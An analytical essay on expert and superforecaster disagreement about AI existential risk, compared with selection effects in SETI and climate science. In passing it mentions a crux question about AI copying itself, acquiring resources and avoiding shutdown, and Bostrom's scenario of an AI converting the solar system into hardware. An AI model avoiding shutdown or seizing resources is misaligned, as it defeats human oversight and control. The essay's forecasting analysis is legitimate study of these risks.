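The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Over four stages, they worked in teams to refine their individual forecasts and written reasons. Each team also summarised its members' arguments. On AI, some members argued that hunting down people in remote places would not be worth an AI's effort. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

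Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, explains how it rewarded careful forecasts for 2050 and 2100, which nobody could check in time to pay participants. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Under this method, called reciprocal scoring, those who predicted the others best scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations, so participants could earn money by persuading the other side as well as by understanding it.

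| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction, among those who answered a later survey | 0.225% | 2% |
| The same people, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The experts gave odds of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

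The last two rows show that little of the disagreement was about timelines. Among people who answered the later survey, the experts' odds were nine times the superforecasters', and six times when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. That assumption closed only about a sixth of the gap in log-odds, and the rest was about what AGI would do once it existed.

The experts were a strongly self-selected group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that an expert who takes months away from a career to argue with strangers about the end of the world is probably unusually open to strange ideas, whereas superforecasters enter tournaments all the time. If the experts who left were less worried than those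 who stayed, the final median overstates the original group's concern, but the dropout rate alone doesn't show whether they were.

The tournament also offers some evidence about temperament. People who gave higher risk estimates for AI tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks too. Knowing a lot about machine learning wouldn't lead someone to expect more deaths from nuclear war, so something more general must have influenced their estimates, perhaps a view of how fragile the world is. But that can't fully explain the disagreement between the two groups, which was largest on AI and smallest on nuclear war.

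### Explaining why so few people moved

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that the stalemate would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, who weigh evidence as probability theory requires. It is less puzzling if they mostly looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely "as the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". Two findings support this explanation. The participants who were most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when their forecasts would soon be checked. They also overestimated other participants' long-range estimates of AI risk.

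A defender of the participants could reply that they reasoned well from different priors. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that Bayesians with the same prior must agree if their conclusions are common knowledge. The proof doesn't cover people with different priors, who can see identical evidence and stay as far apart in log-odds as before.

Different priors could also produce the contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts. Two forecasters could expect the same benchmark scores and the same investment in AI until 2030, but one might think that machines much more capable than people would probably take control, while the other thinks people would keep it. They would agree on every question that resolves by 2030 and disagree enormously about 2100, without either of them trying to avoid embarrassment. Karger and colleagues' first finding could therefore reflect either biased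 reasoning or different priors.

Superforecasters may also have given little weight to the experts' estimate of 3% if they believed that people study AI risk because they already fear AI, and experts may have given little weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% if they believed that superforecasters know little about AI. Either belief would have helped to keep the two groups' estimates apart.

The most worried participants' overestimates of other people's worry are harder to defend, since reciprocal scoring gave them a reason to get this right. The most likely explanation is selection bias: people whose friends and colleagues mostly fear AI expect strangers to fear it too. This shows that some members of the worried group don't realise how unusual their views are, not that the group is wrong about AI.

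Participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower risk estimates. Among the best fifth, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though that group included only five experts. Hadshar says this would justify giving more weight to low estimates if skill at predicting other people's forecasts carries over to predicting events decades away, but nobody knows whether it does. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another.

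The format may also have made persuasion difficult. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the reasoning had faded from memory. The dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant had never learned much from arguing in a slow comment thread and kept wishing for a call. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Four months of written argument persuaded few people in the tournament, but a better conversation might persuade more.

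### The 2023 debate on AI

In April and May 2023, the institute tried to hold a better conversation. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to work together for eight weeks. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Both groups read background material, talked online and by video call, and looked for cruxes, meaning short-term questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long term.

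During the debate, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's odds fell from about 330 times the sceptics' to about 210 times, narrowing the gap by about 8% in log-odds. Some of that narrowing was unrelated to the debate, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to politicians and the public paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

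Lack of effort doesn't explain why the two groups still disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger, the institute's research director, said in an 80,000 Hours interview (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

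In surveys, experts who know more about AI safety are also more worried. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same pattern among AI researchers. Of those who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues warn that worry may lead people to think about the subject. The 2023 debate looks like a small trial of whether thinking about it makes people worry. Eleven sceptics studied the subject for about two working weeks each, and their median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The institute had picked people who already disagreed strongly, though, and someone with no firm opinion might have moved further.

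The participants also mostly failed to find cruxes. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. A negative answer would make the concerned group less worried. Averaged over the possible answers, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Near-term economic effects and most measures of AI progress were weaker cruxes.

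The two groups' views were closer than their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. For a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being, the concerned group gave a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. They differed mainly on speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

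These dates reflected general beliefs about how the world works. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. Concerned participants were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which sceptics distrusted as a way of predicting anything. People could hold all of these beliefs long before hearing of AI safety, and the beliefs mostly survived eight weeks of discussion, as would be expected if they came from temperament. But such beliefs also rest on history, so someone could hold them for good reasons. The sceptics' beliefs were also as persistent as the believers', so if prior beliefs dominate these risk estimates, they dominate the low ones as well as the high ones.

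The groups may have differed in personality too. The sceptics met deadlines more reliably and answered more emails, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group were more open to new experiences. The institute didn't measure either trait.

Both groups said they would change their estimates considerably if their peers did. The institute thinks this is mainly because people would assume their trusted peers had seen something new, rather than because they wanted to fit in. But if the concerned participants' peers are mostly other concerned people, a surprise that reaches one of them will quickly shift them all, and an outsider might mistake the shift for many independent judgements.

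### Short-range questions about AI

The tournament also asked questions that resolved within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. For four questions about AI, the table gives the probability that each group assigned in 2022 to the actual outcome.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
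|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were closer on all four questions, giving the actual outcome between about 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The same few generations of models produced all four results, so the results are not independent. If they were, they would together be 65 times as likely on the experts' view of AI progress as on the superforecasters', which is the product of the four ratios. Counted as a single observation, they favour the experts by about three to one. The true figure is somewhere between, and probably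 nearer three.

Even the experts predicted less progress than occurred. If the group had been selected for misplaced enthusiasm, they should have predicted more. A reader who had discounted their forecasts halfway towards the superforecasters' in 2022, as Eli Lifland was discounting AI safety people's timelines at about that time, would have ended up further from the truth on every question.

It is unclear from the scores why the experts were closer. They might have had a better prior about AI or followed the benchmarks more closely. On climate technology, the generalist superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had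 expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did. AI advanced faster than either group forecast, so the specialists were more accurate there, but they were less accurate on climate technology, which advanced more slowly than either group forecast. A tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field would explain both results, whereas better knowledge of AI would explain only the first. Two fields are too few to establish such a tendency, but the comparison is a good reason not to treat four successful AI forecasts as proof that the specialists understand AI better.

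Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

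### The Riemann hypothesis

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. One was to take a list of long-unsolved mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize), and solve one "without more input from humans". About 250 researchers answered for each task, and their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of doing this one within 27 years, by about 2050. It was the most distant of the six tasks they expected to take more than ten years.

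On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. In September, OpenAI had solved another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

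The survey's wording was stricter than this, because it required AI to solve the problem without human input. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the work, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a key idea near the end. Because the system needed this guidance, the 2050 forecast hasn't strictly failed. But the researchers' date would be about right only if the step from guided to unguided proof were very slow.

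The institute avoided this difficulty by asking its expert panel when AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of this by 2040. The experts gave only a 10% chance by 2027, and the superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. So the experts did no better on this question than people outside the field, and all of them expected slower progress than occurred. After OpenAI's September result, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

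The earliest dates came from volunteers. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median of December 2035 for an AI working independently, with the solution published in a peer-reviewed journal. This condition is harder to meet than the 2023 survey's, yet the date is 15 years earlier. In a separate contest for predictions about 2025, Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 people gave a median 40% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, which it did. Volunteers who forecast AI online are strongly self-selected for interest in it, and that seems to have helped them here. However, only 17 people contributed to the 2035 date.

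### Insiders who expected too much

AI researchers have a longer record of overestimating progress than the last few years suggest. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Five years later hospitals were still training them. Neither man was a professional forecaster, but both had the insider's enthusiasm that critics worry about.

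Surveys contain milder examples. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' forecasts moved earlier for most tasks but later for 11 of 32. The 2016 survey's forecast was a 10% chance that by 2025 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They couldn't, but this is very weak evidence against the forecast, which gave that outcome a 90% chance.

These failures and the recent successes involve different people, questions and decades, so they can't be combined into one score. People also remember confident predictions better than cautious ones, whether they failed badly or succeeded spectacularly. The tournament's questions are more useful than a list of anecdotes because the institute fixed them in advance, put them to both groups and counted every result. On AI capabilities, the results favour the people who expected more progress.

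### From capabilities to risk

Accurate forecasts of AI capabilities lend little support to a high risk estimate. In the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk of any kind. The most and least worried participants also gave similar forecasts for 45 short-range indicators, so the results on those questions could do little to show which group was right about 2100.

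In the 2023 debate, both sceptics and concerned participants thought that AI was about 90% likely to exceed people in most cognitive work by 2100. If an AI catastrophe requires such AI, the median sceptic's 0.12% estimate implies a risk of about 0.13% if the AI arrives, and the median concerned participant's 20% implies about 23%. Becoming certain that such AI was coming would therefore raise the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

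This is too simple in one respect, because AI that arrives early leaves less time to make it safe. When the superforecasters in the tournament assumed AGI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. A sceptic who has been surprised by how fast AI improved should therefore probably raise their estimate of the risk, perhaps severalfold. But 1% is still half of the experts' estimate without that assumption, and a sixth of their estimate with it.

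People have drawn different conclusions from the Riemann proof. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could be fatal, called the actual proof the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams raises the possibility that the ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. The proof is strong evidence about what AI can do in mathematics. But the danger in Bostrom's story comes from what the machine does to get the proof, and that wasn't tested when a model worked with a mathematician to produce code for others to check.

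Risk estimates are also harder to measure than forecasts of benchmark scores. In a survey that the institute ran alongside the tournament, college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. They gave much lower numbers after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. One of the institute's employees thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, since most experts had existing views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody tested this. If wording shifted the experts' estimates even tenfold, the shift would be larger than the gap between them and the superforecasters.

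The third step of the selection argument is wrong about capabilities, where plentiful evidence has moved both insiders and outsiders. By 2026 the superforecasters on the institute's panel expected AGI slightly sooner than its experts did. On risk, the third step has held up so far, and it applies to sceptics as much as believers.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one on when AGI arrives. It would be much weaker evidence on whether 0.38% or 3% was the better estimate of extinction risk, because people on both sides had already allowed for the possibility of AGI and still disagreed about what it would do.

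## Comparisons with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and with climate science

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) and climate science face much the same accusation as AI forecasting, that they attract people who already believe in what the field studies. SETI researchers look for signs of technology on other worlds, mostly radio signals, and people who think aliens exist have more reason than others to join them. Sceptics about global warming say something similar about climate scientists. Climate scientists have had more evidence with which to correct their views, because they have been able to compare decades of projections with measured temperatures, while SETI researchers have never found what they are looking for.

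### Sixty years without a signal

In 1960 the astronomer Frank Drake observed two nearby stars for about 150 hours with a radio telescope in West Virginia and found no sign of a civilisation. Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected past contacts with technological species*, notes that more than sixty years of searching have produced no confirmed detection, perhaps only because researchers have explored so few of the possibilities. A signal could come from any direction, at any frequency, strength and time. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, combined eight such dimensions into one search space and calculated how much of it several large radio searches had covered. The fraction was about the same as the volume of a large hot tub or small swimming pool relative to the Earth's oceans.

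Searches have covered roughly one part in a hundred quadrillion of the search space. If a single detectable transmitter were hidden at random in that space, decades of silence would be almost exactly as likely as if there were none, so the silence should barely change anyone's estimate of the odds that one exists. The fraction depends on where researchers draw the boundaries of the search space, and Wright and colleagues published a program that lets others draw them differently. With boundaries similar to theirs, though, a hopeful researcher could search for a whole career, find nothing, and have almost no reason to become less hopeful.

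The third step of the selection argument is that evidence is too weak to move people far from where they started. This fits SETI better than it fits AI forecasting. In *SETI as a Science*, the sociologist David Swift, who interviewed SETI's pioneers, lists "Does the phenomenon exist?" among the difficulties the field faces as a science. People who forecast AGI are also studying something that may not exist for a long time.

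Like AGI forecasters, SETI researchers rely on judgement for their most important numbers. Drake wrote his famous equation in 1961 as the agenda for a meeting. It estimates *N*, the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect:

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

In the Drake equation, *R* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*ₚ is the fraction of stars with planets, and *n*ₑ is the number of planets suitable for life around each of those stars. The next three factors are the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that develop communications technology. *L* is how many years such a civilisation lasts. In Science News' *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, Drake put *R* at 10 and said that the traditional 0.5 for *f*ₚ should probably rise to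 0.8. Astronomers can check those two factors with telescopes. For the last four, Earth is the only known example, and its value of *L* is still unknown.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that using single best guesses for unknown factors makes the answer look much firmer than it is. Suppose the other factors would give 10,000 civilisations in the galaxy if life arose on every suitable planet. Someone who guesses that life arises on one in ten expects 1,000 civilisations. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be one in ten or one in a trillion still expects 500 on average, but sees an even chance that we are alone in the galaxy. When Sandberg and colleagues used realistic ranges, they found a substantial probability that there is no other intelligent life in the observable universe.

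### One planet, two conclusions

A debate in the 1990s between the astronomer Carl Sagan and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr shows how little the evidence constrained people's estimates, since the two mostly agreed on the facts. Sagan argued that life must be likely because it appeared on Earth almost as soon as conditions allowed, though he admitted he was extrapolating from one example. Mayr agreed that life was probably common, but he observed that high intelligence had evolved in only one small group of primates, and he considered SETI's chance of success effectively zero. Sagan replied that Earth had produced intelligence with about five billion years still available for evolution.

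In Mayr and Sagan (1996), Mayr attributes disagreement about what fraction of planets have conditions as suitable as Earth's to differences in optimism: "Which figure you choose depends on your optimism." AI Impacts also gives general optimism as its first example of a factor other than knowledge of AI that affects a person's AI timeline.

Mayr also made a selection argument about disciplines, repeatedly suggesting that SETI's supporters were almost all physical scientists and that biologists knew better. Sagan answered in *The SETI Debate* that he had easily found distinguished biologists, including Francis Crick and Stephen Jay Gould, to sign a 1982 petition in support of the search. This shows that some biologists approved, but Sagan had chosen whom to ask. The petition's rationale was that only observation could settle whether extraterrestrial intelligence exists, so even a biologist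 who thought it very unlikely could sign.

People's surroundings also seem to have influenced their estimates. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) describes how SETI scientists projected worries about their own civilisation onto others. Drake presented his equation, with its term for how long civilisations last, during the nuclear arms race. In 1965 the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky gave the creation of artificial intelligent beings as an example of a crisis that might be fatal to a civilisation. Many SETI researchers now expect any aliens they find to be machines. No SETI researcher had observed another civilisation, so the changes in what they imagined must have had other causes, including real developments on Earth.

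### How people came to search

In an interview for Foreword Reviews' *They Believe*, the historian Lawrence Squeri compares SETI with religion, and the interviewer finds that the fervour of SETI's founders had much in common with religious impulses. If so, SETI might resemble the philosophy of religion, where most specialists were believers before they entered the field. But the histories of individual researchers don't fit this pattern as neatly.

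Jill Tarter, one of SETI's best-known researchers, told Harvard Gazette's *Is anybody out there?* (2018) that she had stumbled into the work. A Berkeley astronomer who had been given an obsolete computer for a new search recruited her because she knew how to program it. She had also assumed since about the age of ten that some creature on another world was probably walking along a beach and looking up at our Sun. That belief didn't get her the job, but it may have made the job easier to accept, which would make her a less useful comparison for colleagues who had always wanted to look for aliens.

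The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison made the first published case for a radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence in *Searching for Interstellar Communications* (1959). They recommended listening to nearby Sun-like stars at a wavelength of 21 centimetres, where hydrogen emits radio waves, because astronomers anywhere would know that wavelength. They thought the probability of success was hard to estimate, "but if we never search the chance of success is zero". Someone persuaded by this argument could join the search without believing it would probably succeed, because even a small chance of such an important discovery justified a considerable effort.

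Cocconi and Morrison were confident that other civilisations existed but unsure whether a search would detect them. They wrote that no theory gave a reliable estimate of how often planets, life or advanced societies arise, yet concluded a few sentences later that there are civilisations near some star rather like the Sun. They would have counted as strong believers in a survey about whether aliens exist, but not in one about the odds of detecting them. Similarly, a person can join AI forecasting fairly sure that AGI will come one day but very unsure whether it will come within twenty years.

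Neither Cocconi nor Morrison made a career of SETI. According to Morrison (1985), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Search for Extraterrestrial Communications*, the idea came out of work on gamma rays. Morrison had shown that they could cross the galaxy, and Cocconi wondered whether other beings might be producing beams of them. Morrison thought their 1959 paper original but rather eccentric. Suggesting an idea in passing takes less conviction than spending thirty years on it, so SETI's founders may be weak evidence about the people who stayed in the field.

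Some researchers who stayed in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence have made confident predictions. The Associated Press (1983) reported that Drake was confident of contacting life in space before the end of the century. He pointed to improving technology, since the first search had listened to one channel and a new one would soon listen to 128,000. The equipment improved as expected, but the contact didn't happen. Nobody knew how much listening a detection would take. Forecasters who extrapolate AI progress have the same problem when they have to guess how much progress AGI requires.

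Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, said in Scientific American (2011) that the search would succeed within two or three decades unless something was fundamentally wrong with its assumptions. In *If ET Exists, We’ll Find Him in the Next 20 Years* (Nautilus, 2016), he bet a cup of coffee that evidence would arrive by 2035. He described himself as "optimistic by nature" but insisted that his hope rested on the logic of the search. He wrote that many of his colleagues thought he would lose, so interest in a question evidently doesn't give everyone in a field the same timeline.

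### What astrobiologists believe

The best data come from astrobiology, the wider study of life beyond the Earth. For *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues surveyed scientists between February and June 2024 to test whether sceptics stay out of astrobiology. They asked whether respondents agreed that at least a basic kind of extraterrestrial life probably exists somewhere in the universe. Of the 1,055 scientists who replied, 521 were astrobiologists (a 44.6% response rate) and 534 worked in other fields (38.2%).

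Among the astrobiologists, 86.6% agreed, compared with 88.4% of the other scientists. The difference is small and in the opposite direction from what self-selection would produce. If the respondents were random samples of the two groups, it is unlikely that the share of astrobiologists who agree is more than about two percentage points higher than the share of other scientists. Only 0.4% of astrobiologists (about two people) strongly disagreed, compared with 2.4% of other scientists (about thirteen). Vickers and colleagues tentatively suggest that astrobiologists are less likely to reject extraterrestrial life but no more likely to accept it. People who consider the subject pointless may well avoid it, but they are too few to affect the average much.

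Believers could select into astrobiology just as plausibly as into AI forecasting, but the expected gap did not appear on the main measure. This counts against assuming selection whenever a field's subject appeals to believers.

However, the surveys asked a question that was easy to agree on, as Vickers, a philosopher of science at Durham University, explains in an article about them. Suppose the universe has 100 billion billion habitable worlds, and life has only a one in a billion billion chance of starting on each. About a hundred worlds would then have life, so even someone that pessimistic ought to agree that extraterrestrial life probably exists. Optimists and pessimists can therefore give the same answer even if their estimates of how often life starts differ by many orders of magnitude. A survey asking AI forecasters and economists whether machines will ever outdo people at most mental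 work might also find no gap between the two groups. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate agreed on much the same question but disagreed enormously about the pace and danger of AI.

In the surveys, 67.4% of astrobiologists also agreed that complex life probably exists elsewhere, and 58.2% agreed that intelligent life does. Vickers's article can be read as attributing the second figure to other scientists, but according to the paper, they answered only the question about basic life. The surveys therefore can't be used to compare the two groups' belief in intelligent life, which is what would draw someone to SETI.

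Astrobiologists are also a poor stand-in for SETI researchers. Vickers and colleagues defined astrobiologists broadly, including, for example, chemists who study how life began on Earth. They say very few respondents had careers that assumed extraterrestrial life exists, and suggest this is one reason they found no selection effect in agreement. Similarly, a survey of "AI researchers" in which most respondents worked on improving speech recognition would show little about professional AGI forecasters.

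The surveys tested Mayr's idea about disciplines and found no significant difference between physicists' and biologists' answers. But Mayr didn't disagree with Sagan about basic life, and the only biologists who answered about intelligent life were already in astrobiology.

Science enthusiasts may be more convinced than astrobiologists that intelligent aliens exist. *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2025) covers 6,114 people, mostly graduates with a strong interest in science, and nearly all of them believed in intelligent aliens. The sample doesn't represent the public, and the astrobiologists may look more cautious partly because almost a third of them chose the neutral answer. Still, a reader who treats enthusiasts as an unbiased baseline could conclude that training in astrobiology makes people sceptical.

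The participants also underestimated how many people in their social circles shared their belief, by about 46 percentage points. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, by contrast, the most worried participants overestimated other people's worry. Believers in aliens may keep quiet for fear of ridicule, whereas people worried about AI may talk mostly to one another.

### Reactions to two possible discoveries

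Two announcements in 2025, both presented in headlines as historic, tested how readily astrobiologists accept evidence for something most of them already think likely. In April, researchers reported possible traces of molecules associated with life in the atmosphere of K2-18b, a planet orbiting another star. In September, NASA announced a possible sign of ancient life in a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls. The rock's "leopard spots" are mineral rings of a kind that microbes often make on Earth, according to Durham University's *Could it be aliens?* (2026).

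Vickers, Cowie and colleagues emailed 1,270 astrobiologists soon after each of two announcements of possible signs of life, on K2-18b and in a Martian rock. *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life* reports that 6.6% of the 496 who replied about K2-18b agreed that scientists had probably found life there, and 65.3% disagreed. Of the 424 who replied about the Martian rock, 15.1% agreed and 44.6% disagreed. If astrobiologists were hoping to find alien life, that didn't lead most of them to accept weak evidence. They also judged the two cases differently, as would be expected if they were responding to the evidence.

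This is limited reassurance, because someone can think life exists on billions of worlds and still doubt that it exists on a particular one. Scepticism about K2-18b therefore doesn't contradict the earlier survey or show that its respondents had reached their general view carefully. No one asked scientists outside astrobiology, who might have been even more sceptical. Vickers and colleagues converted the answers into average probabilities of 28.4% for K2-18b and 40.8% for Mars, counting every neutral answer as 50%. Without the neutral answers, the averages fall to about 20% and 35%.

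The researchers plan to repeat both surveys in 2028, after other scientists have studied the claims. The surveys don't track individuals, so they can't show who changed their mind, but a collective change in either direction would be informative. Surveys in AI forecasting could use the same design, with the same questions asked soon after an impressive result and again three years later.

Vickers and colleagues warn against reading their 86.6% as proof. They borrow a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that rates agreement among scientists separately from the quality of the evidence and allows high confidence only when both are strong. They think moderate confidence is justified for basic life elsewhere. One reviewer objected that the evidence was effectively zero. A panel of four people at the UK Centre for Astrobiology discussed the evidence for about twenty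 minutes and rated it seven out of ten. The panelists were also insiders, so their score is open to the same doubt as the survey.

### The charge against climate scientists

The simplest form of the charge against climate scientists is that people who worry about the planet go into climate science and then find reasons to worry. The atmospheric physicist Richard Lindzen, a prominent critic of warnings about global warming, made a related argument about selection within the field. *Climate of Fear*, his 2006 article in the Wall Street Journal, argued that alarm attracts research money and that scientists who dissent lose their grants and suffer ridicule. If so, the field's consensus would partly reflect which scientists were able to stay in it, whatever they believed when they entered.

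Surveys of scientists show the pattern that self-selection would produce. For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked Earth scientists whether human activity was a significant factor in changing global temperatures, and more than 3,000 replied.

| Group | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits | 47% |
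| Meteorologists | 64% |
| All respondents | 82% |
| Climatologists who mostly publish on climate change | 97% |

The last group had only 77 members, but later surveys found the same pattern. In *Consensus Revisited* (2021), Krista Myers and colleagues surveyed 2,780 geoscientists and found that 91% to 100% agreed that people are warming the planet, with agreement generally rising with expertise.

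AI Impacts found the same gradient in predictions of human-level AI, with groups closer to AGI research predicting earlier dates. The climate figures could come from self-selection, if economic geologists who became alarmed about warming moved into climatology. They could equally come from learning, since climatologists know more about the climate than economic geologists do. Theism is also far more common among philosophers of religion than among other philosophers. The gradient alone can't prove bias, since that would mean dismissing climatologists, or knowledge, since that would mean deferring to philosophers of religion about God.

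Politics does seem to influence some experts. Neil Stenhouse and colleagues surveyed members of the American Meteorological Society for *Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming* (2014). Members with more expertise in climate were more convinced that people cause warming, but political ideology also predicted members' views, and the strongest predictor was how much agreement they perceived among scientists. The critics are therefore right that experts' opinions depend on more than evidence about the atmosphere, but this doesn't settle whether those opinions are wrong.

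### What answers the charge

The best reply to the charge that climate science attracts people already worried about warming is that the theory is older than the profession. Around 1860, John Tyndall measured how gases such as carbon dioxide absorb heat radiation, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by several degrees. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a steam engineer, argued that burning fuel was already warming the world. Fear of warming can't explain Arrhenius's and Callendar's conclusions, because Arrhenius thought it would be pleasant for people in cold countries and Callendar thought it would keep the glaciers away.

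The greenhouse theory of global warming has also been tested against a rival explanation, that the Sun has become brighter. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, the layer above it. A brighter Sun should warm both. Measurements from satellites and weather balloons have since shown that the stratosphere has cooled, which a wish to find global warming would not produce.

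Some climate measurements come from people who were, if anything, selected for doubt. John Christy and Roy Spencer, two well-known critics of climate alarm, have long maintained a satellite record of the temperature of the lower atmosphere. At first it showed little or no warming. Other researchers found errors in the early analysis, including one caused by satellites losing altitude, and the corrected record shows warming, though less than most others. The physicist Richard Muller, who had questioned the quality of earlier temperature studies, started a new analysis partly funded by a foundation associated with the Koch family, who opposed climate regulation. In 2012 he announced that the warming was real and that people had caused almost all of it. If insiders and doubters get the same result from separate data, how they were recruited matters much less.

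Finally, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures later observed. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. The paper found no sign that the models systematically predicted too much or too little warming, whereas a field whose members joined because they were alarmed should have tended to predict too much.

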